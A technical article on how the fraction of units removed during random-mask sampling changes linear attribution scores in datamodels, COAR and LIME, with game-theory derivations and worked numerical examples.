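# How the fraction removed during sampling changes linear attribution scores

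## Random masks, linear surrogates and the fraction removed

In machine learning, attribution means tracing a system's output back to the parts that contributed to it. These can be features of an input (words in a sentence, patches of a photograph), training examples, or components of the model itself, such as the filters of an image classifier. Separate research communities developed methods for each kind of part. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these methods are more alike than their terminology suggests. All three communities use a technique the paper calls linear approximation. The researcher repeatedly removes parts at random, records the output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present. Each part's coefficient is its importance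 score.

Anyone who estimates linear attribution scores by removing random subsets has to choose how much to remove each time, such as half of the training set or a twentieth of the filters. This choice changes the scores and therefore the conclusions that a reader can safely draw from them.

### The procedure

A unit is one removable part of the system, and the intact system is the system with every unit in place. A mask is a list with one entry per unit, 0 if the unit is removed and 1 if it is kept. The kept fraction, or density, is the share of units kept in a random mask, written p. The ablation fraction is the share removed, 1 − p.

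The researcher first picks a single number to explain, for instance how strongly a classifier favours the right label for one particular photograph. Then comes a large batch of random masks. For each mask z the researcher runs the system with the masked units missing and records the number that comes out. Last, a regression finds the intercept b and the coefficients w that make

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

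match the recorded numbers as closely as possible, usually in squared error. This g is the linear surrogate, a cheap stand-in for the system. Its great convenience is that the predicted cost of losing any set of units is the sum of their coefficients. If three units have coefficients 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, the surrogate predicts that dropping the first and the last lowers the output by 0.1, and nobody has to run the system again to find out.

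This property is also the main limitation. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear surrogate of this kind gives each unit one fixed contribution whatever else is present, so it cannot represent two data sources that duplicate each other, or two that help only in combination.

### Training images, filters and words

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used individual training examples as their units. They drew a random subset of a training set, trained an image classifier on it from scratch, and recorded the classifier's margin on a target image, meaning its raw score for the correct label minus its highest raw score for any wrong one. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and FMoW, a collection of satellite images of which they used 21,404 for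 training. Each trained network yields a margin for every target image, so one pool of networks can be used for thousands of regressions, one per target. The pool still has to be large, and for CIFAR-10 with half the images kept, they trained 300,000 networks at about 17 seconds each, or roughly two months on a single A100 graphics processor. Their regressions include an L1 penalty on the total absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, because they reasoned that a given prediction probably does not depend on every training image.

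Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. COAR removes components of one trained model, such as convolution filters (the small pattern detectors inside an image network) or single rows of a weight matrix, and leaves the training data unchanged. Shah and colleagues remove a component by setting its weights to zero, so each mask requires one run of the model on the input in question and no retraining. They used between 50,000 and 200,000 masks for each image model and fit the linear surrogate by ordinary least squares without a penalty.

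Zeroing removes a filter less cleanly than leaving a photograph out of a training set removes the photograph. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation is not removal, since a zeroed filter stays in the network and pushes downstream activations to values they would not normally take. Ilyas and colleagues make a related point about pixels, which are hard to remove cleanly. So when a heavily ablated model behaves strangely, part of the strangeness may come from the method of ablation rather than the importance of the zeroed units.

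LIME is the oldest of the three methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier's prediction on one input by approximating the classifier locally with a simpler model. LIME hides parts of the input, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a sparse linear model to zero-or-one indicators of which parts were visible. It gives less weight to samples with more of the input hidden, so its effective density depends on the weights as well as the masks.

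### Putting the fractions on one scale

α is the fraction kept in the datamodels paper but the fraction removed in the COAR paper. The switch is easy to miss because Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Mądry co-wrote both. An α of 10% means that 90% of the training images are removed in datamodels, and that 10% of the network's filters are removed in COAR. The table converts both to p. Its last column gives the number of units missing from each mask, calculated by multiplication.

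| Method and system | Units | α as published | Kept fraction p | Units missing per mask (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training images | 10, 20, 50, 75% (kept) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 | 45,000; 40,000; 25,000; 12,500 |
| Datamodels, FMoW | 21,404 training images | 20, 50, 75% (kept) | 0.20, 0.50, 0.75 | 17,100; 10,700; 5,350 |
| COAR, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% (removed) | 0.90 | 230 |
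| COAR, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% (removed) | 0.95 | 1,140 |
| COAR, ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 82,944 weight-matrix rows | 5% (removed) | 0.95 | 4,150 |
| COAR, GPT-2 | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% (removed) | 0.975 | 1,610 |
| COAR, Phi-2 | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% (removed) | 0.975 | 1,390 |

ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are image classifiers, GPT-2 and Phi-2 are language models, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. The entry for the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 is slightly uncertain because one appendix of the COAR paper gives 5% removed, while the main text and the appendix on design choices both give 10%.

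As the last column shows, every mask for the ImageNet ResNet-50 still removes more than a thousand filters at a density of 0.95. None of the surrogates in the table was fitted using the intact system or a system with only one unit removed.

Researchers also differ in how they draw a mask at a given density. Datamodels and COAR use subsets of fixed size, so at p = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 every mask keeps exactly 25,000 images. The alternative is to keep each unit independently with probability p. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, after drawing p at random for each mask. With independent sampling at p = 0.5, the number of images kept has a standard deviation of about 112, which is negligible for most purposes in a set of 50,000. Independent sampling makes the algebra simpler because keeping one unit does not change the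 probability of keeping another. With a fixed subset size, keeping one unit slightly lowers that probability because fewer places remain.

If every mask keeps exactly k units, adding a constant c to every coefficient and subtracting ck from the intercept leaves all the fitted predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine which version is right. In datamodels the L1 penalty selects one, and in a plain least-squares fit the numerical solver does. The ranking of units stays the same because every coefficient moves by the same amount, but the predicted effect of removing r units from the intact system shifts by rc.

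### What a reader may want to know

People consult importance scores with different questions in mind, and the questions call for different experiments.

The single-removal effect, which statisticians call leave-one-out, is the intact system's output minus its output when one unit is removed and everything else stays. For example, it measures how much a classifier's output on an image of an aeroplane would change if one particular photograph had never been in the training set.

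A developer may instead want to know the effect of removing a random group. For example, they may expect to lose an arbitrary tenth of a dataset, or want to know how a network copes with scattered damage. The effect depends on the fraction removed, so the question is incomplete without it.

Most practical uses involve removing a chosen group. Ilyas and colleagues search for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes a classifier mislabel a given test image. With a linear surrogate, the most damaging set of a given size is the images with the largest coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues then retrain without those images to check whether the classifier really mislabels the test image. Shah and colleagues use COAR scores to pick filters to zero out so that a network forgets a class of objects, or stops reacting to a trigger that an attacker planted in its training data.

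Only the random-group question matches the masks used in the fit, and only if the share removed is the same. The other questions require extrapolation. In their tests of chosen groups, Ilyas and colleagues removed at most 1,280 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which leaves p above 0.97, but they made the predictions with a surrogate fitted at p = 0.5. The removed images were also far from a random sample, since several of the selection rules picked images for their closeness to the target or for their large coefficients. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guaranteed in advance that this would work. How well it works has to be tested, and the answer may differ between single units and chosen groups.

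### How researchers score a surrogate

The usual test is to draw masks that weren't used in the fit, run the system on them, and correlate the true outputs with the surrogate's predictions. Shah and colleagues compute a Pearson correlation for each input and average over inputs. They choose the test fraction separately from the fitting fraction, so they can check a surrogate both at the fraction used to fit it and at other fractions.

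For training data, the standard version is the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation between predicted and true outputs over random subsets of the training set. It applies to any method that gives each example a score, whether or not the method itself used masks. A common setting keeps half the data. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100 such subsets, or 64 for diffusion models, and trains a model from scratch on each. Because training is random, two runs on identical data can disagree about a given image, so *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes a protocol that averages several training runs per subset. Ilyas and colleagues used 100 networks per held-out subset when they compared predictions with expected margins.

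*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists three general-purpose metrics: correlation with leave-one-out effects, the linear datamodeling score, and brittleness (whether removing the top-scoring examples flips a prediction). These correspond closely to the single-unit, random-group and chosen-group questions, respectively. The same paper calls the linear datamodeling score one of the most widely used, so much of the published evidence on data attribution is about removing random groups, often random halves. A method can score well on this metric and still poorly predict the effect of the removal a reader cares about.

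Correlation also ignores the size of the predicted effects, so doubling every coefficient leaves it unchanged. This is harmless if the scores are only used for ranking. But predicting whether removing forty images will push a margin below zero requires calibration, meaning that predicted and actual effects agree in size. Heidari and colleagues report squared-error measures, which are sensitive to errors in size, and they list results for joint removals and unseen subsets in separate columns.

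### One unit, several scores

Two surrogates fitted to the same learning algorithm, training set and target image can rank training images differently if one uses p = 0.1 and the other p = 0.5. An image near the top of one ranking may be nowhere near the top of the other. Ilyas and colleagues found such cases in CIFAR-10, where the lower density sometimes found near-duplicates of the target that the higher density missed, and sometimes the reverse.

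Noise may explain some of the difference between the two densities, but not all of it. These regressions estimate 50,000 coefficients from noisy training runs, with 1.5 million networks at p = 0.1 and only 300,000 at p = 0.5. But Ilyas and colleagues also built a toy version with 125 data points, where they could use a million subsets and treat sampling error as negligible. Even there, the choice of density changed which effects the surrogates predicted well.

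If the output were a sum of fixed contributions, one per unit, then with enough independent masks every density strictly between 0 and 1 would return the same coefficients. The disagreement between densities must therefore come from the part of the system's behaviour that such a sum leaves out, and the density must affect how that part is divided among the units. Lin and colleagues note that the sampling distribution affects what their score measures. In 2022, Ilyas and colleagues said they still lacked a clear theoretical account of the fraction's role.

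## What a coefficient measures at a given density

Much of the theory that Ilyas and colleagues found missing in 2022 already existed in cooperative game theory, which studies how to credit individual players for what a group achieves. One way to score a player is to form random groups that every other player joins with probability p, then average the difference the player makes to them. A linear surrogate fitted to random masks recovers exactly this average if the masks keep each unit independently with probability p.

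Write f(S) for the output when S is the set of units present. The average marginal effect of unit i at density p is

bᵢ(p) = E[f(S with i) − f(S without i)],

where E is the mean over random draws in which each of the other units is present with chance p.

### The coefficient theorem

Suppose a researcher keeps each unit independently with probability p, where 0 < p < 1, and can run the system on unlimited masks. Then the linear surrogate with the smallest mean squared error has wᵢ = bᵢ(p) for every unit i, which can be proved using only covariance.

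1. At the best fit, the error f − g averages zero and has zero covariance with every mask entry zᵢ. If some covariance remained, a small change in wᵢ would reduce the squared error. So f and g have the same covariance with zᵢ.
2. The covariance of g with zᵢ is a sum of terms wⱼ Cov(zⱼ, zᵢ). Independence makes all of them zero except the term for i itself, which is wᵢ p(1 − p), because a zero-or-one variable with mean p has variance p(1 − p).
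3. Let m₁ be the mean output over masks that contain i, and m₀ the mean over masks that lack it. The overall mean is pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀, so Cov(f, zᵢ) = pm₁ − p[pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).
4. Equating the two covariances gives wᵢ = m₁ − m₀. Since the presence of i is independent of everything else, the other units have the same distribution in both kinds of mask, and m₁ − m₀ is therefore bᵢ(p).

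The intercept, written w₀ from here on to distinguish it from bᵢ(p), equals the mean output minus p times the sum of the coefficients.

Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, credit Hammer and Holzman with first showing that when every subset has equal weight (p = 0.5), the fitted coefficients are the Banzhaf value, an older measure of voting power. Ding and colleagues then solved the fitting problem for players who join independently with any probabilities. Building on that solution, Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, showed that each coefficient is an average marginal effect and called it the weighted Banzhaf index.

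Machine learning researchers derived the result later and by a different route. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version only for p = 0.5. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) extended it to every density strictly between 0 and 1. The short covariance proof above follows *Task-Aware Datamodel-Based Column Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), where the units are columns of recorded driving and flight data that a controller can use or ignore. The paper also notes that the coefficients generally depend on the inclusion probability.

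Step 4 also implies that, with unlimited masks, subtracting the average output of the masks without i from the average output of the masks with it makes a regression unnecessary. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, accordingly treat datamodels and empirical influence, an earlier method based on such averages, as essentially equivalent in theory. They note that the two can perform differently in practice, partly because datamodels use an L1 penalty.

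Saunshi and colleagues showed that, in the present notation, an L1 penalty of strength λ moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/(2p(1 − p)) and sets to zero any coefficient whose magnitude is below that amount. The cut-off is 2λ at p = 0.5 and about 5.6λ at p = 0.1 or 0.9. Changing the density without retuning λ therefore also changes how many units get a nonzero score.

Steps 2 and 4 of the proof rely on units entering independently. *Influence and Interaction Indexes for Pseudo-Boolean Functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2014) considers regressions on one unit at a time and shows that every unit's coefficient is an average of marginal effects only if the units enter independently. Datamodels and COAR use fixed-size subsets, which violate this condition slightly.

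### The surrogate as a tangent plane

Suppose each unit i is present independently with its own probability xᵢ, and let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the mean output. F is the sum over all subsets S of f(S) times the probability of drawing S. This function is the multilinear extension of f, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced. At the corners of the cube, where every xᵢ is 0 or 1, F equals f. Between the corners, F interpolates these values and is linear in each variable when the others are fixed.

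F is linear in xᵢ, so its partial derivative in xᵢ is its value at xᵢ = 1 minus its value at xᵢ = 0. That difference is the mean effect of adding unit i. So bᵢ(p) is this derivative at the point (p, p, …, p), as Marichal and Mathonet prove.

Together with the formula for the intercept, this gives a geometric picture of the whole surrogate:

g(z) = F(p, …, p) + Σᵢ bᵢ(p)(zᵢ − p).

The surrogate is the tangent plane to F at the point (p, …, p), on the diagonal from the empty system to the intact one. Using it to predict the effect of a removal from the intact system means extending the plane to the corner (1, …, 1) and its neighbours, so the prediction can be wrong if F curves in between.

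The chain rule also provides a useful check: the slope of mean output plotted against density, taken at p, equals the sum of all the coefficients at p. Where a little more ablation makes the output drop sharply, the coefficients must be large in total, even if no single unit matters much when the rest of the system is intact.

On the diagonal, bᵢ(1) is the single-removal effect, because every other unit is present at p = 1. At p = 0 every other unit is missing, so bᵢ(0) is the effect of adding unit i to nothing. The Banzhaf value is bᵢ(0.5), and the Shapley value is the average of bᵢ(p) over all p. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of scores as weighted averages of bᵢ(p).

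Reliability engineers use the same quantity to find which part of a machine matters most. In their setting, f is 1 if the machine works and 0 if it has failed, and xᵢ is the probability that component i is working. As Marichal and Mathonet explain, the average marginal effect is then the probability that the state of the machine depends on whether component i works. This probability depends on how reliable the other components are. For example, a backup generator matters more where the mains supply often fails.

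The two ends of the diagonal can only be limits of fits. At p = 1 every mask is the same, so zᵢ never varies and step 4 would divide zero by zero. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and claims that single-removal effects do not arise as the coefficients of any natural linear surrogate. That seems a little strong, because a regression on the intact system and its n single-removal versions has n + 1 observations and n + 1 unknowns, and it fits the observations exactly with the single-removal effects as coefficients. But such a regression only relabels n measurements that the researcher has already made, so it saves no work and gives no information about larger removals.

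### How fast a coefficient changes with density

Take two units i and j and a random set of the others. Their average interaction at density p is

Iᵢⱼ(p) = E[f(S with both) − f(S with i only) − f(S with j only) + f(S with neither)].

It is positive if each unit is worth more in the presence of the other, and negative if each makes the other less useful. In terms of F, it is the second partial derivative in xᵢ and xⱼ at the point (p, …, p). Moving p moves all the chances at once, so the chain rule gives

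dbᵢ/dp = Σⱼ Iᵢⱼ(p), summed over all units j other than i.

No term for i itself appears, because F is linear in xᵢ. The slope of a unit's coefficient with respect to density is therefore the sum of its average interactions with all the other units at that density. If unit i doesn't interact with any other unit, its coefficient is the same at every density.

The slope formula holds only for a small step in p. For a large step, a conversion formula in Marichal and Mathonet gives the exact change. It adds higher-order terms to the pairwise one: (p′ − p)² times the interactions of i with pairs of other units, (p′ − p)³ times its interactions with triples, and so on. In principle, then, a single fit that included all the interactions at one density would determine the coefficients at every other density. A linear surrogate omits the interactions, so nobody can convert a published list of scores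 from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95.

The higher terms can matter even where the pair terms are zero. In Marichal and Mathonet's example of a three-player majority vote, the output is 1 if at least two players are present. The average interaction of any two players is 1 − 2p. It is positive at low p, where the third player is usually absent and both of the two are needed, and negative at high p, where the third is usually present and either one is enough. Each player's coefficient is 2p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at p = 0.5, where the pair interactions are zero. A researcher who measured pair interactions only at that density might conclude that the system was additive. Removing one player at a time from the full set would give all three a score of zero, because the other two still form a majority.

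A coefficient can also change sign as p changes. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) study image features that may raise a classifier's score for the correct class when little else is visible, but lower it when the rest of the image is visible. In their controlled experiment, a red marker appears on every dog image and some cat images, so the classifier can learn to associate the marker with dogs. The marker's average effect on the cat score declined almost linearly as more of the other image content was shown. They found the same pattern in natural photographs from the Salient ImageNet dataset. They prove that if a feature's average effect declines in this way, any score that gives more weight to fuller contexts will rate the feature lower. Raising p gives fuller contexts more weight, so bᵢ(p) falls as p rises. The proof assumes the decline, and part of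 the measured curve at low density may reflect how the classifier handles blanks, because a fixed baseline has replaced most of the content in those images.

Saunshi and colleagues concede that the mathematics allows an arbitrary system to behave very differently at p = 0.5 and at p = 0.6. Their hunch is that a trained network would not change much when its training set grows by a fifth, but they leave to future work how much coefficients shift in practice between such similar densities.

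### Substitutes and complements

Two extreme cases show where the interactions come from. Suppose k units are substitutes, so that any one of them brings an output of 1 and further ones add nothing. Unit i then makes a difference only if the other k − 1 are all missing, and

bᵢ(p) = (1 − p)^(k−1).

If the k units are complements, and the output is 1 only when all of them are present, unit i makes a difference only if the other k − 1 are all there, and

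bᵢ(p) = p^(k−1).

When five units are substitutes for one another, each scores 0.66 at a density of p = 0.1, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9. If the five are complements instead, each scores 0.0001, 0.06 and 0.66 at those densities. Substitutes therefore score higher at low densities and complements at high ones.

Special cases of both formulas appear repeatedly in the literature, usually at p = 0.5 and without mention of density. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) finds that when training points in a cluster are interchangeable, each point's Banzhaf value halves with every point added to the cluster. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026) derives a Banzhaf value of 2^(1−k) for each of k players who succeed only together. Both values halve with each addition because the Banzhaf value uses a density of p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, each added interchangeable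 point would divide the score by ten, while each added required player would reduce the other players' scores by only a tenth.

The complement formula extends to any output function, because any such function is a constant plus a weighted sum of complement groups, some with negative weights. Marichal and Mathonet show that the coefficient of unit i is the sum, over every group T that contains i, of the group's weight times p^(|T|−1), where |T| is the number of units in the group. When p is near 0, the coefficient is close to the unit's solo contribution. At p = 1, every group that includes the unit counts in full, regardless of its size.

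Large groups could make Saunshi and colleagues' hunch fail. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the coefficient of a unit in a group of k complements grows by a factor of 1.2^(k−1). The factor is 1.2 for a pair and about 32 for a group of twenty. Both scores at p = 0.5 might be too small to tell from noise, and the score for the group of twenty certainly would be, at roughly two millionths.

In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 rankings, the lower density sometimes revealed near-duplicates that were missing at the higher one. The substitutes formula may explain this, because near-duplicates can substitute for one another and so should score higher at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.5. Cases where near-duplicates appeared only at the higher density need another explanation, such as complementary images or noise in the regressions.

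### A three-unit example

Consider a system with three units. Unit A adds 0.3 whenever it is present. B1 and B2 are substitutes that are jointly worth 1: either one brings the full 1, and the second adds nothing. The intact system has an output of 1.3, and in general

f = 0.3z_A + z_B1 + z_B2 − z_B1 z_B2.

A interacts with nothing, so its coefficient is 0.3 at every density. Each B changes the output only when the other is missing, so each has a coefficient of 1 − p. The mean output is 0.3p + 2p − p², and subtracting p times the sum of the coefficients leaves an intercept of p². The coefficients also agree with the slope formula, since the interaction between B1 and B2 is −1 at every density and each B's coefficient falls by 1 as p goes from 0 to 1.

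| Quantity | True value | Fit at p = 0.1 | Fit at p = 0.5 | Fit at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of A | – | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coefficient of B1, and of B2 | – | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Intercept (output with nothing present) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Output of the intact system | 1.3 | 2.11 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Output with B1 and B2 both missing | 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Cost of removing A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
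| Cost of removing B1 alone | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of removing B1 and B2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The ranking flips at p = 0.7. Below that density each B outranks A, and above it A outranks both. Each ranking is right for a different number of removals. When one unit is removed, removing A does the most damage, 0.3, while removing a single B does none. The scores at p = 0.9 correctly rank A first, but those at p = 0.1 and 0.5 rank each B above A. When two units are removed, removing B1 and B2 does the most damage. The scores at p = 0.1 and 0.5 correctly rank these two highest, while the top two at p = 0.9 are A and one B, and removing them does only 0.3 damage.

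All three surrogates predict that removing B1 alone lowers the output, when the true drop is zero. This error shrinks steadily as p rises, but over the same range the predicted drop for removing both Bs goes from nearly twice the true value to a fifth of it. At p = 0.5 the prediction for the pair is exactly right, but only because the surrogate overstates the output by 0.25 both with the two Bs present and with both missing, so the errors cancel. With three substitutes instead of two, the surrogate at the same density would predict a drop of 0.75 for removing them all.

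At p = 0.1, most masks lack both Bs, so the surrogate predicts the output without them almost exactly (0.31 against 0.3). Nearly all its error is in predicting the intact output. As a result, its coefficients add up to a drop in output of 1.8 when both Bs are removed, while the actual drop is 1.0. Researchers usually add up coefficients, but most have also measured the intact output, and here they could get a better estimate by subtracting the predicted 0.31 from the measured 1.3, which gives 0.99. This method has no advantage at p = 0.9, where subtracting the predicted 1.11 from 1.3 gives 0.19, no better than the 0.2 from the coefficients.

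### The variance that a linear fit misses

The part of the output that no linear surrogate can reproduce also has an exact formula. The standardised mask entry (zᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p)) has mean 0 and variance 1. For each set T of units, multiplying the standardised entries gives one product. Under independent masks at density p, these products are uncorrelated, and every output function f is a weighted sum of them. The weights are the Fourier coefficients of f at density p, and the size of T is the degree. "Fourier weight" means the sum of the squared coefficients.

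Products of degree one are just single mask entries, so the linear surrogate captures all of the weight at degree one and none above it. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that the smallest mean squared error any linear surrogate can reach is the Fourier weight of degree two and higher. In terms of interactions this is

Σ (p(1 − p))^|T| · I_T(p)², summed over all sets T of two or more units,

where I_T(p) is the average interaction among the units in T. The density enters twice, once through the factor in front and once through the interactions themselves.

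In the three-unit example, the only interaction is between the two Bs, and the linear fit misses a variance of (p(1 − p))². It explains 95% of the total variance (its R²) at p = 0.1, 70% at p = 0.5 and 55% at p = 0.9. The surrogate at p = 0.1 fits its own masks best, but it predicts a drop of 0.9 when one B is removed from the intact system, which actually causes no drop. The surrogate at p = 0.9 has the worst fit of the three but the most accurate prediction for that removal. R² rises again closer to the intact system, reaching 90% at p = 0.99, because masks that lack both Bs become so rare.

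Saunshi and colleagues estimate the missed variance without fitting the surrogate. They train networks on pairs of random training subsets that overlap more than they would by chance, multiply the two outputs, and average over many pairs. As the correlation ρ between the subsets goes from 0 to 1, this average follows a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients are the Fourier weights at degree zero, one, two and so on. Fitting a low-degree polynomial at a few values of ρ therefore separates the linear part from the rest. For an accuracy of ε, the method needs on the order of 1/ε³ trained networks, regardless of the number of training examples. Karchmer and colleagues use the idea to let a customer with little computing power check scores bought from a supplier with much more. The supplier does most of the training and the customer repeats a random sample of the runs, so the customer needs to train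 only about 1/ε² networks.

Saunshi and colleagues applied their estimator to 1,000 test images and found a normalised residual below 0.1 for almost half of them. This is weaker support for linear surrogates than it sounds, because they normalise by the mean square of the output, which includes the squared average, and not by its variance. If an image's margin averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, its mean square is 26, so its normalised residual would be at most 1/26, or about 0.04, even if the linear surrogate explained none of the variation between training sets. This probably also explains part of their other finding, that the fit looks best for images that the networks get confidently right or confidently wrong.

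The variance a linear fit misses also depends on which output it predicts. Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve in the share of closely related training images present. Because the probability saturates, the related images act as substitutes once there are many of them, and their coefficients change with p. The log-odds of the same probability follow a straight line, so there are no interactions, the linear fit is perfect, and the coefficients are the same at every density. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this is why margins, which behave much like log-odds, worked so well for Ilyas and colleagues. Real networks do not fit the model as neatly, since the CIFAR-10 surrogates whose rankings changed with density were already predicting margins.

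## The case for removing little, so that the system stays intact

The case for light ablation is that p should stay close to 1, so that every system in the sample still does roughly what the intact one does. Someone who asks which filters a classifier relies on wants to know about the intact classifier. If a researcher zeroes half of its filters, the remaining network may give the same few labels to almost every photograph. A surrogate fitted to such networks would mostly describe how a broken classifier fails, and even an accurate description of those failures could explain little about the original.

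The tangent-plane picture also favors removing few units, but for a different reason. The closer p is to 1, the less curvature can distort a prediction about the intact system. If units interact only in pairs, the gap between a coefficient and the single-removal effect is exactly 1 − p times the sum of the unit's interactions, so the gap at p = 0.95 is a tenth of the gap at p = 0.5. This holds even if no ablated system breaks down. Breakdown makes the predictions worse, because the output may then change abruptly between the heavily ablated systems and the intact one.

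### How COAR's fraction was chosen

Shah and colleagues used the first of these arguments to set COAR's ablation fraction. They reasoned that removing too many components could degrade a model until it is "no longer representative of the original model". To find out when this happens, they removed random fractions of the components of their three image classifiers and measured each model's accuracy and the correlation between its outputs on individual images before and after ablation.

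Both quantities fell in all three classifiers as the fraction removed increased. Removing 1% of the filters did little harm to the ResNet-18. Removing 15% of the components greatly reduced the accuracy of the two ResNets but not of the vision transformer. Shah and colleagues chose 5% and 10% accordingly, and concluded that the right fraction depends on the architecture and the task.

The paper describes the two measures as heuristics and gives no threshold below which a model stops being representative. The vision transformer could apparently have tolerated more than the 5% removal used, since it held up at 15%. The measures can set at most an upper limit on the fraction, because both look best when nothing is removed, which leaves a regression nothing to fit. How far below that limit to go depends partly on the compute available, since light ablation removes each unit in only a few masks.

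### Weakening units instead of zeroing them

The upper limit also depends on what "removing" a unit means. In a second experiment on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the chosen filters instead of setting them to zero. The outputs stayed highly correlated with those of the intact network even when 30% of the filters were halved. COAR scores fitted to halved filters predicted the effects of further halvings with an average correlation above 0.75 for most fractions from 1% to 40%.

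A simplified model shows why halving is so much gentler. Suppose the output is linear in the strength of each filter when the other filters stay fixed, just as F is linear in each xᵢ. A kept filter has strength 1 and a halved one has strength 0.5, so at density p the mean strength is (1 + p)/2. The fitted coefficient of filter i is then

½ bᵢ((1 + p)/2).

Halving 30% of the filters therefore gives coefficients half the size of those from zeroing 15% of them, but otherwise the same. Individual masks also differ less from the average. The variance of a filter's strength is about 0.05 when 30% of filters are halved and about 0.13 when 15% are zeroed.

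The formula is only a guide, because real networks are not linear in the strength of each filter. It does fit another finding by Shah and colleagues, that the scores from halving and zeroing point in nearly the same direction (high cosine similarity) and that the halving scores predict the outcomes of zeroing. Cosine similarity and correlation are both unaffected by the scores' overall size. Under this model, anyone using halving scores to predict how far an output falls when filters are zeroed would therefore have to double them first.

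### Retraining on less data

When the units are training examples, removing half of them doesn't damage the system in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues retrained from scratch for every subset, so all of a network's weights had adapted to the data it received. They report the following accuracies. The percentages in brackets, calculated from their figures, give each accuracy as a share of the accuracy with all the data.

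| Share of training set kept | CIFAR-10 accuracy | FMoW accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.00% | 33.76% |
| 75% | 91.77% (99%) | 31.16% (92%) |
| 50% | 89.61% (96%) | 25.97% (77%) |
| 20% | 81.62% (88%) | 14.70% (44%) |
| 10% | 71.60% (77%) | – |

Removing half of the CIFAR-10 training images lowers a classifier's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, much less than a ResNet loses when 15% of its filters are removed. The effect of removing a given fraction can therefore depend heavily on the kind of unit, so "removing little" is better judged by how much the system's behaviour changes than by the fraction removed.

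The accuracy lost by training on less data also varies between datasets. A model trained on half of FMoW loses as large a share of its accuracy as one trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10. This is probably because FMoW has far fewer images per class, about 345 on average compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. Half of FMoW leaves about 173 images per class, while a tenth of CIFAR-10 still leaves 500.

Some of the decline at low densities may come from shorter training rather than from missing images. Ilyas and colleagues list one set of training settings for CIFAR-10, with 24 passes over the data. If they used these settings for every subset size, a network trained on a tenth of the images also took only about a tenth as many update steps as one trained on all of them.

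The argument that a heavily ablated system is a different system is weaker here, because Ilyas and colleagues set out to explain a learning algorithm, not one network. A network trained on half the images is a normal product of that algorithm. But someone who wants to know why a deployed classifier, trained on all the images, made a certain prediction still has to extrapolate from the smaller training sets to the full one. The tangent-plane argument therefore still applies to their question, even though every network in the sample is properly trained.

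### Inputs with many blank patches

Input features are the opposite case, because no one can train the missing part away. A photograph can't have a hole in it, so a tool that hides part of the image has to cover that part with something, often black pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. When they hid a random half of each image, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered black squares look somewhat like a crossword puzzle, so the network seemed to be classifying the mask.

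Predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues hid the least relevant patches first. They used the WordNet hierarchy of concepts to measure how close in meaning each changed label was to the original. With 25% of the image hidden, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to the picture.

This also affects linear scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked features. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. Hiding the features that LIME ranked highest also flipped the ResNet's predictions no faster than hiding random features. The coefficients apparently reflected the network's reaction to blank patches more than the importance of what the patches covered.

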